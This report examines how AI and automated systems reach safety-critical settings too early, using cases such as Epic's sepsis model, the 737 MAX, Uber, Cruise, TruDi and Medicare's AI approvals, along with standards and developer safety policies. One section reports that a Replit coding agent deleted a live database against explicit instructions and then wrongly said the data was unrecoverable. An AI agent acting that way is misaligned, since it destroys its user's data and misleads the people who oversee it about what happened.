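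Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to pay for clinical trials of their AI devices. Insurers cover cleared devices whether or not there is evidence that patients benefit, and investors value a start-up largely by whether it has clearance. A company that spends three years on a trial may therefore gain no advantage over a rival that didn't run one.

The trials that companies do run often leave out patients doctors will use the device on. Of the 34 trials, nine had fewer than 100 participants, and only nine reported results for separate groups of patients. Five of the 12 cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant women. In an emergency, a doctor might use the software from one of those five trials on a pregnant patient without knowing whether it works for her.

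### Epic's sepsis model

The best-documented case of early deployment in hospitals is a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis. Prompt treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague. In 2018, Epic released a model that calculates each patient's risk from the hospital's records every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. MedCity News (2021) reported that many hospitals used such software despite little published data on its accuracy.

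Epic reported that the model had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports a University of Michigan test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The model had an AUROC of 0.63 and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), and about seven in eight of these alerts were false.

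The model did find 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly. These are the patients a warning could have helped. But staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one of them, and people who see that many unhelpful alerts tend to start ignoring them.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when doctors acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored warnings that came after doctors had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients. In safety engineering terms, this was a validation failure. Epic had built and tested a model that predicted when doctors would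 recognise sepsis, but hospitals needed one that recognised it before doctors did.

Epic told Healthcare IT News, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. That would reduce false alarms, but the model would miss even more cases than the 67% it already missed. Epic also said that hospitals could tailor the model to their own practice. This is a better answer, but each hospital would have to discover for itself that the model needs tailoring.

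A later study from the same university, covering about 77,000 adult patients, tested how much the model depended on doctors' own suspicions. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers included predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs in the record that doctors were already worried.

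*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared several of Epic's models with the results of outside studies. The table gives each model's AUROC, with the outside results pooled.

| Epic model | Reported by Epic | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
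| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figures were about right for one model and far too high for some others, and a hospital could not have told from the figures alone which were accurate. An average from other hospitals would not have shown how well a model would work at a particular hospital either, because performance varied between them. In one group of nine hospitals, the sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72.

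Epic released a second version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun the work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan researchers published their criticism. The new version uses an international clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data.

The updated sepsis model is clearly better than the old version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, each of which had first trained it on its own data. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. On predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. For the cases it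 caught, the typical warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors acted, depending on the health system.

The new version still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts.

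The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available. At Michigan, this rule excluded 30% of sepsis cases, so the model gave a usable warning in only about 42% of all cases. Doctors may well recognise sepsis in many of the excluded patients without help, since these patients are already very ill when they arrive. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the model reduced deaths.

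According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one. Some of those organisations may have found that the old version works well enough on their patients. Any that never checked have spent years relying on a model that outside studies found to perform poorly, even though a much better one was available.

Any hospital that switched on the first version of the model without checking its predictions against the hospital's own patients deployed it prematurely. None of these studies shows that the model killed anyone, and doctors could still diagnose sepsis as they had before. But a hospital could have checked the model with fairly little effort by running it for a few months without showing anyone the alerts, then counting how many cases it caught before the doctors did.

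### How many hospitals test their AI

Software that writes notes or schedules appointments usually isn't on the FDA's list, so surveys give a better picture of how widely hospitals use AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) uses 2025 survey answers from 2,203 hospitals to estimate that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI, which produces text or other content, as chatbots and AI medical scribes do.

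*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) put the share at 32% in the previous year's survey. But the 2024 question covered only generative AI built into a hospital's record system, while the 77% also includes separate tools. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, nearly double the 2024 share and slightly more than the 56% of hospitals that in 2024 had either adopted the technology or planned to within a year. A hospital counts as a user even if only one department has the software, so these figures don't show how many doctors use it.

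Everson and colleagues studied hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, such as models that predict sepsis or readmission. They found that 66% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy on their own patients. Only 53% had tested most or all of them for bias, meaning worse results for some groups of patients, and 53% monitored most or all of them after installation. About a third did none of these things for most of their models.

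*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) used the same survey but reported somewhat higher figures, 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias, perhaps because it left out different hospitals. These were up from 63% and 45% in 2023, but in 2024 more than four in ten hospitals still did not check most of their models for bias.

The survey did not specify how large a test had to be, so a hospital could report testing after checking only 100 old records. Its questions were about predictive models, whose forecasts a hospital can compare with what later happened to the patient. Generative AI is harder to check because there are many acceptable ways to write a discharge summary, and somebody has to read each summary to find out whether it leaves out a drug.

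Hospitals that test their models can also be quick to adopt new ones. In 2024, 28% of hospitals that did none of the three kinds of check already used generative AI, compared with 61% of those that did one kind. This may be because large hospital groups have the staff for both testing and adoption. Among hospitals that did all three, 40% used generative AI and another 40% planned to within a year, so the most thorough hospitals may have been taking a little longer to prepare.

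When a hospital doesn't test an AI tool, its staff have to find the errors as they work. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, argues that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for a mistake. The report draws partly on focus groups with nurses, which can reveal such problems but not how common they are.

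### Whether AI spreads slowly in critical work

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields. If they are right, premature deployment should be fairly rare, because organisations are already cautious where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals are a good place to test this claim, since they are heavily regulated and mistakes there can harm patients.

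The speed of adoption is a reason for concern. Richwine and colleagues say that generative AI spread through US hospitals faster than electronic health records did between 2011 and 2014, when the federal government was paying large incentives for them. One reason may be that many hospitals no longer have to install AI as a separate product, because their records vendor can offer it to all its customers in a single update. More than half of the hospitals in the survey use Epic's records system, and those hospitals were about 20 percentage points more likely to use generative AI than similar hospitals with other systems.

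Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that most of this growth was in less dangerous work. Hospitals most commonly used generative AI to write up visits, and doctors can correct a note before they sign it. 73% of hospitals used it this way, while only 34% used it for discharge summaries. 41% used predictive software to recommend treatments, but the survey's definition of predictive AI includes older statistical formulas.

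The mission creep that Shaw warned about weakens this reply. A hospital that spent a year getting its doctors used to an AI scribe could add drug orders in an afternoon, and the survey would have recorded it throughout as using AI for notes.

The sepsis model is a stronger counterexample because it was designed to warn of a deadly condition. It reached hundreds of hospitals within about three years, before outsiders had properly evaluated it, and hospitals were slow to replace the first version with a better one.

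The narrower claim that hospitals are slow to let AI act without a person's approval may still be true. The survey asked what hospitals use AI for, but not whether anyone has to approve what it does.

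## Investigations of accidents and failures

Surveys can show that an organisation skipped a test, but they rarely show the consequences. Investigators who study a single failure can often trace the harm back to a decision if they can get the records. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, a US congressional committee collected about 600,000 pages of documents. But when a software agent wiped a company's database in 2025, the public learned little beyond what the heads of two companies posted online.

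### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under aviation's mature safety process, and the aircraft contained no AI. Its larger engines made it less stable than earlier 737s in some conditions, so Boeing added MCAS, conventional software that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 on board.

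The code responded to a false reading as Boeing had designed it to. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing's own analysis had found that a false activation could be catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds to react. In 2012, one of its test pilots took longer than that in a simulator. The final design still relied on pilots to react in time, and federal guidelines assume they need only four seconds.

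Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. In March 2016, two Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail more strongly at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. But the committee's staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

Boeing had a hazard analysis but did not ensure that its safety requirements addressed the findings. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny. In 2015, a Boeing employee asked whether the failure of one sensor could trigger MCAS. The employee was an "authorised representative", one of the people Boeing pays to check its work on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived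 "undue pressure".

Much of the pressure came from Airbus, whose new A320neo competed with the 737. Boeing managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 the company cut 2,000 hours from the repeat testing of the aircraft's electronics. A summary of a June 2013 meeting shows most directly that a commercial concern influenced what Boeing told its regulator. Employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might have "a greater certification and training impact".

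The evidence on how the aircraft crashed is strong, because a false sensor reading set off the same software both times. It is less conclusive on the role of pressure. A countdown clock does not prove that anyone skipped a check, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the work of its Democratic staff, who were working toward new laws. Other causes also contributed, including the Lion Air sensor, which came from a repair shop that later lost its FAA certificate.

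Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification of the 737 MAX had complied with the rules. If so, the case is more worrying for AI, because a hospital could adopt aviation's whole process and still fail in the same way if it let the people who want the product decide which of its functions count as critical.

### Uber's test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, used experimental Uber software that was meant to drive a mapped route by itself while an employee watched the road. The table covers the last six seconds before the crash, using data from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents.

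| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | The car continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | No change |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | No change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not in the car's path | No change |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path | The software planned to steer around her |
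| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path | The software held back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path | The software sounded an alert and began to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | | The employee took the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a marked crossing. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the software did not brake hard even to reduce the impact.

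The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman moved. Its braking system prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

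Uber relied on the employee to make up for these design failures. But the employee was streaming a television show on a phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. An attentive driver could probably have avoided the woman or hit her at a lower speed. The NTSB named the employee's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its staff among the contributing factors.

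Uber was also largely responsible for the failure of supervision. In the autumn of 2017, it reduced the number of employees in each car from two to one, which allowed it to put more test cars on the road. It had a camera pointed at each driver but seldom checked the footage, even though its checks over 11 months had caught 18 employees breaking the rule against using phones. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

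Uber knew that people cross roads in unexpected places, because it used motorised dummies to train its drivers for this. It relied on the driver to handle the hazard, then removed the second operator from the car. The report documents that Uber wanted to test more cars, but not whether this was because it feared a rival.

The causal evidence is better than in any of the AI cases that follow, because independent investigators had sensor data, video and phone records. It also shows that Uber could have removed some of the danger beforehand. By December 2018, the company had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's automatic braking could stay switched on. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car began braking more than four seconds before impact. That simulation was Uber's own, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, found in track tests that Volvo's standard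 automatic braking could avoid hitting a dummy in similar conditions or greatly reduce the car's speed.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

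Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's report with an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024). Exponent calculated that to avoid the woman, the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane, but it started 0.25 seconds before. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, although earlier braking might have made the impact less severe.

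The dragging is much harder to excuse. The car had labelled the crash a side collision, according to Fortune (2024), and did not detect that anyone was underneath. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions because a car stopped in a traffic lane endangers others. But a hazard analysis should have identified when pulling over would be dangerous, and required the car to stay where it was unless it could rule those situations out. Cruise had remote staff who could assist its cars, but the investigators never established exactly what those staff saw that evening.

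Cruise's service in California ended because the company was not candid with regulators. By the morning after the accident, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but Cruise's representatives did not mention it in their meetings with regulators that day. They played, or tried to play, a video of the whole accident and waited for questions, but in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit, alleging that the company had shown it only part of the accident.

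Cruise was under pressure to protect its reputation. Early news reports wrongly blamed its car for the first collision, and one executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Its leaders focused on correcting that mistake, and they kept giving journalists an incomplete account after learning that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators, but the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. Later in 2024, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving the federal road safety regulator a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise left the dragging out of its written report the day after the crash and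 did not correct the omission in a second report ten days after the crash. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deal that postpones prosecution. A company may settle for many reasons, but the admission deserves more weight than the earlier finding by Cruise's own lawyers.

The programmer Luu writes that the conduct condemned in the Quinn Emanuel report is normal for technology companies, and probably more open than at most large ones. If so, other companies that move from ordinary software into critical applications may also have to learn that regulators expect to hear the worst fact first.

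### The TruDi navigation system

TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations, when an instrument may pass close to the brain and major arteries. In 2021, its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that TruDi would use machine learning. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points.

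*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, examined problems reported with the surgical device TruDi after AI was added to it. In TruDi's first three years or so on the market, without AI, the FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. The FDA has since received at least 100. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, including two who had strokes. Most of the injuries allegedly happened after TruDi misled surgeons about the position of their instruments.

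Both stroke patients are suing. One alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI "as a marketing tool", that a surgeon warned of unresolved problems, and that the company lowered its safety standards to rush the product out. The same patient alleges that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence linking TruDi or its AI to any injury, and that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. Reuters could not verify the claims, and a court order keeps some of the supporting material secret.

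The number of reports per year rose about ninefold, which could have several explanations. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often, the risk per operation did not change. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and publicity or a lawsuit can prompt people to report older ones. The timing alone doesn't show that the AI caused the increase. Acclarent may have changed other parts of the system at the same time, and finding a path through the anatomy is a different task from tracking an instrument. The same surgeon performed both operations that led to strokes, which makes it harder to tell whether the device or the way it was used was responsible.

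An investigator could learn more by counting the operations performed before and after the update and running both the old and new software on the recorded data from each operation. Without such a comparison, the TruDi case warrants investigation but does not prove that AI caused harm.

The 80% goal is hard to interpret without knowing what the company was measuring. But if the lawsuit is right, the goal was a poor substitute for a safety requirement. A surgeon working near an artery needs to know how far the displayed position can be from the true one, and how often the error is larger than that. The FDA might not have asked for a trial on patients, since most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route.

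### Medicare's treatment approvals

The US government is testing AI in decisions about who gets treatment. Medicare, its health insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, has traditionally paid for most procedures without prior approval. Under a six-year pilot called WISeR, doctors in six states must now request approval for 15 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain. Technology companies chosen by the government use AI to assess the requests.

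Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, describes an 83-year-old man in Seattle whose doctors asked three times for a spinal injection. They were denied each time, and the patient learned that AI was involved only after the third denial. The Washington State Medical Association says that some patients have waited four weeks or longer, although the government had told doctors to expect an answer within 72 hours. Some companies have also struggled to explain their denials.

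The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, says it chose these treatments because doctors often overuse them or because they have a history of fraud and waste. It cites an official estimate that Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services of minimal benefit, so some denials may spare patients a procedure that would not have helped them. The agency also requires a clinician at the technology company to review every denial the AI proposes.

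This case involves budget pressure and a government that wants to lead the world in AI, but no competitor. The pilot is limited in size, as economists who favour staged approval recommend. But the government enrolled patients without asking them, and doctors complain that it hardly consulted anyone. It could have first run the software on real requests without acting on its answers, and compared those answers with those of independent doctors. This would also have shown whether the companies could answer within 72 hours.

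The evidence of delay comes mainly from doctors, who have long disliked asking for approval, and it doesn't show how much of the delay is due to AI. Slow human reviewers could have caused the same waits. To separate the two, the agency would need to compare the AI with human reviewers handling similar requests, and publish how often each wrongly refused treatment. It would also need to report how often the clinicians overrule the AI, since a rate near zero would mean either that the AI is very good or that the review is a formality.

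### An agent that deleted a live database

AI agents can do damage directly, without a person such as a doctor or driver in between. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. By Lemkin's account, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. It also wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered.

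Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a public post and called it unacceptable. Within days, the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything.

The customer and the supplier agree on what the agent did, so there is little doubt about the immediate cause. Nobody has shown why the agent did it. It gave an explanation when Lemkin asked, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation unrelated to how it arrived at an action.

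Replit's agent had permission to delete live data, and the only safeguard was an instruction in English. A technical block would have stopped the command however the agent interpreted that instruction. Neither company has described what pressure Replit was under, but the quick repair suggests that a safer design was feasible before release.

A list of business contacts is not a critical application, and Lemkin got the data back, but an agent with the same permissions in a hospital could delete patients' medication records. Restoring them the next day would not help a patient who had missed a dose overnight.

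### Normalisation of deviance

Investigators often find that people knew about a problem for a long time and carried on. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, explains how this can happen, using the case of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986 and killed seven astronauts. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, although the design did not allow for such damage. Each time, the shuttle came back safely, and engineers concluded that this amount of damage was acceptable. In the 1986 launch, on an unusually cold morning, a seal failed completely.

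Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way repeated success gradually changed the engineers' idea of what was normal. They did not think they were breaking rules or gambling with lives. The theory therefore applies only when people accept a known departure from a standard because of a run of successes.

Uber's case fits the first two conditions well. The company knew that its drivers sometimes used their phones and that pedestrians crossed where the software did not expect them. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles if each trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop. That record may have been reassuring, but it was weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, even with no deaths over that distance, the fleet's death rate could have been nearly 500 times that of human drivers.

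The third condition is unproven. The NTSB does not cite anyone at Uber arguing that the cars were safe because nothing had happened so far. Uber said it removed the second employee because a new tablet had made the job simpler. The theory may explain the driver's behaviour better than it explains Uber's, since the driver had completed the route 73 times with the software in control.

Vaughan's theory does not fit the design of the 737 MAX. Boeing employees raised doubts about MCAS before the aircraft carried any passengers, so there was no run of successful flights to make those doubts seem unimportant. Boeing relied on an untested assumption about pilots and had a commercial reason not to examine it closely. The theory also does not explain why the Cruise car dragged the woman, since nobody seems to have known about the flaw that caused it to do so. It may help to explain Cruise's silence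 afterwards, if Luu is right that technology companies have long told people only part of the story without facing consequences.

### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, was less hopeful that better habits could prevent disasters. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and which are tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. In such systems, small failures, each harmless on its own, eventually combine into a large one. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact.

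The Cruise accident comes closest to this description. It happened only because a hit-and-run driver threw a woman into the next lane, the Cruise car mislabelled the collision, and the car followed a normally sensible rule about pulling over. The Uber crash illustrates Perrow's warning about safety devices, since two systems that could each have prevented it had radars that interfered with each other.

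But the investigators also found that people had foreseen important parts of these accidents, or easily could have. A Boeing employee had asked about the single sensor three years before the first crash. Uber resolved its radar conflict within nine months once it had a reason to. The 737 MAX was tightly coupled, but its crashes were not normal accidents in Perrow's sense, because they began with one faulty part and followed a path someone had already pointed out.

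Perrow's defenders could reply that every accident looks foreseeable afterwards, because engineers raise hundreds of concerns about a new aircraft and investigators search the files for the one that came true. This is a fair reason not to judge Boeing by a single question from 2015. It applies less to the simulator test, in which Boeing's own pilot called the result catastrophic.

The theory is more useful as advice on design. Replit reduced coupling by separating its databases, so a mistake in development could no longer immediately reach live data. The Medicare pilot is loosely coupled because doctors can appeal or resubmit a request before the patient suffers lasting harm. This slack helps only if somebody uses it in time, and an elderly patient's condition can worsen while the request is being reconsidered.

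### What a handful of failures can't show

All six cases became public because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often AI fails or whether skipping a safety step makes failure more likely. If half of all deployers skipped hazard analysis and the analysis did no good, about half of all accidents would still involve deployers that skipped it. To find out whether hazard analysis helps, researchers would also have to study deployers that skipped it and had no accidents.

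Dramatic cases can also give a misleading impression of a whole technology. The October 2023 accident was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving, and Waymo's much larger fleet has since had a good record on injuries. Investigations of individual accidents are more useful for showing how a failure happens and whether somebody could have prevented it at reasonable cost than for judging a technology's overall safety.

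Measuring accident and failure rates requires systematic reporting, which varies widely in quality by field. The NTSB can independently investigate the worst crashes that self-driving car operators must report. Regulators still depend on companies to report truthfully, as Cruise's false report shows. The NTSB's mandate covers transport, so it does not investigate a hospital's drug orders or a deleted database.

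The FDA collects reports on medical devices, but they often lack detail and do not include the number of times a device was used. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. Only about 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Other reports may concern a broken cable, or an AI error that the person filing the report did not recognise.

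Reports can also be wrong. At least 16 claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. The company reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one, but it declined to explain fully what had happened in each case. The FDA now has fewer people to check such claims, after a unit that assessed medical AI lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in early 2025.

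*ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) reports that ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, has opened its reporting network to AI-related risks. A useful report on the drug-order tool would need to include the model version, the draft it produced, what the doctor and pharmacist did with that draft, and how many orders the hospital processed in the same period.

Reports of failures that hurt nobody may be the most valuable. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down on another flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit realised what was happening and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the tail control. The captain recorded the warning messages in the maintenance log but not the use of the switches, so the next crew took off without knowing about that fix. A hospital loses the same kind of information when a pharmacist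 corrects a mistaken daily methotrexate order without reporting it.

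## How AI developers and standards bodies apply safety engineering

Older safety-critical industries write the lessons of accidents into standards, which manufacturers must meet before they can sell new products. AI has had few thorough accident investigations, and standards bodies have only recently begun to cover it. Leading developers have meanwhile written their own safety rules, mainly to prevent catastrophes such as a biological weapons attack.

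### Standards for AI in critical systems

Engineers have traditionally shown that a system always behaves the same way and that this behaviour is safe. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, points out that AI developers use very different methods from those conventional safety standards recommend. The developers therefore have to argue for safety another way, and there are no generally agreed norms for doing so.

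ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report from two international standards bodies, helps engineers determine how far existing safety standards apply to AI. It sorts AI technologies into three classes. Engineers can develop and check class I technologies using those standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify, but nobody has yet identified sufficient methods for class III. A language model that reads doctors' notes would probably belong to class III. The report also covers designs in which conventional software keeps AI-controlled equipment safe, much as the hospital's guard does.

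ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI components in road vehicles. The manufacturer derives safety requirements for the component from the hazards of the whole vehicle, controls the quality of the training and test data, and uses evidence to argue that the component meets the requirements. The manufacturer then has to keep monitoring the component on the road.

UL 4600 applies to whole autonomous products, such as driverless cars and lorries. A company following it writes a safety case that covers its design decisions, risk assessments, tests and protective measures, with evidence and reasoning for each claim. The National Academies committee calls it a good example of how to develop safety cases. But UL 4600 sets no pass mark, such as a maximum crash rate, so two companies can follow it while accepting very different risks.

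In aviation, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft in 2025. The first version covers models that finish learning before installation. Until regulators accept such a standard, manufacturers have to agree with them case by case on the evidence that a learned component needs.

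None of these documents is binding unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes it so.

| Document | Scope | Status | Foundation models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions, in any industry | Guidance | In general terms only |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Voluntary specification | Only as part of a vehicle |
| UL 4600 | Whole autonomous products | Voluntary standard | Only as part of the product |
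| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Machine learning in aviation | Draft in 2025 | Not written for them |

No standard in this list therefore closely fits a hospital that buys a drug-order tool, though the hospital could still borrow from them. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) summarises a panel of car, robotics and safety experts who thought that hazard analysis and layered protection remain highly relevant to systems that learn. Engineers would have to extend these methods to cover training data, unpredictable behaviour, and performance that drifts.

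### Why learned components fall short

Some of the gap comes from the technology itself. An engineer can specify ordinary software in writing, but the National Academies committee found that the specification of a learned component is in effect its training data, which can never cover every case. The component may also learn to rely on irrelevant features of that data. The committee describes a system meant to tell bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. If the test pictures came from the same collection, snow would appear behind the bears in those too, and the system would pass.

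Training usually reduces the average number of errors, which favours common cases over rare ones. A drug-order model could improve its average by getting slightly better at repeat prescriptions and much worse at children's chemotherapy. The committee concluded that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they give too little weight to rare events and can't guarantee consistent performance across their operating domain.

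One proposed approach is to divide the operating domain into scenarios and set a separate accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where errors do more harm. Engineers then collect training data until the AI component meets every target. A separate team collects the test data, so that the two sets are less likely to have the same gaps.

The committee also wants components to estimate their uncertainty accurately. Predictions of a pedestrian's path made with 99% confidence, for example, should be right 99% of the time. The rest of the system can then act cautiously when confidence is low. A car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead can slow down, and an order tool that can't read a dose could leave the box empty for the doctor to fill in.

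Unfamiliar inputs are harder to handle. Each component should have a detector that raises an alarm when an input is unfamiliar, but engineers can test the detector only on the kinds of unfamiliar input they have already thought of. The committee found that nobody can check before deployment whether these resemble the unfamiliar inputs the system will receive. Developers therefore have to keep finding new cases after deployment and retraining the component, and each retraining weakens the evidence from earlier tests.

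Most of the committee's examples involve cameras and vehicles, where the company that builds the system can often train its own components. A hospital that buys a language model can't choose the training data, but it can still test the model in each scenario and use it only in those where it passes.

### What developers test before release

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. Nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would make a model dangerous without further safeguards. The most common concerns are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and automation of AI research. Nine companies also set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

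In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside its older Preparedness Framework, to explain how its practices fit recent laws. The new framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. It sets out tiers of capability for three of these four risks. For example, a model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

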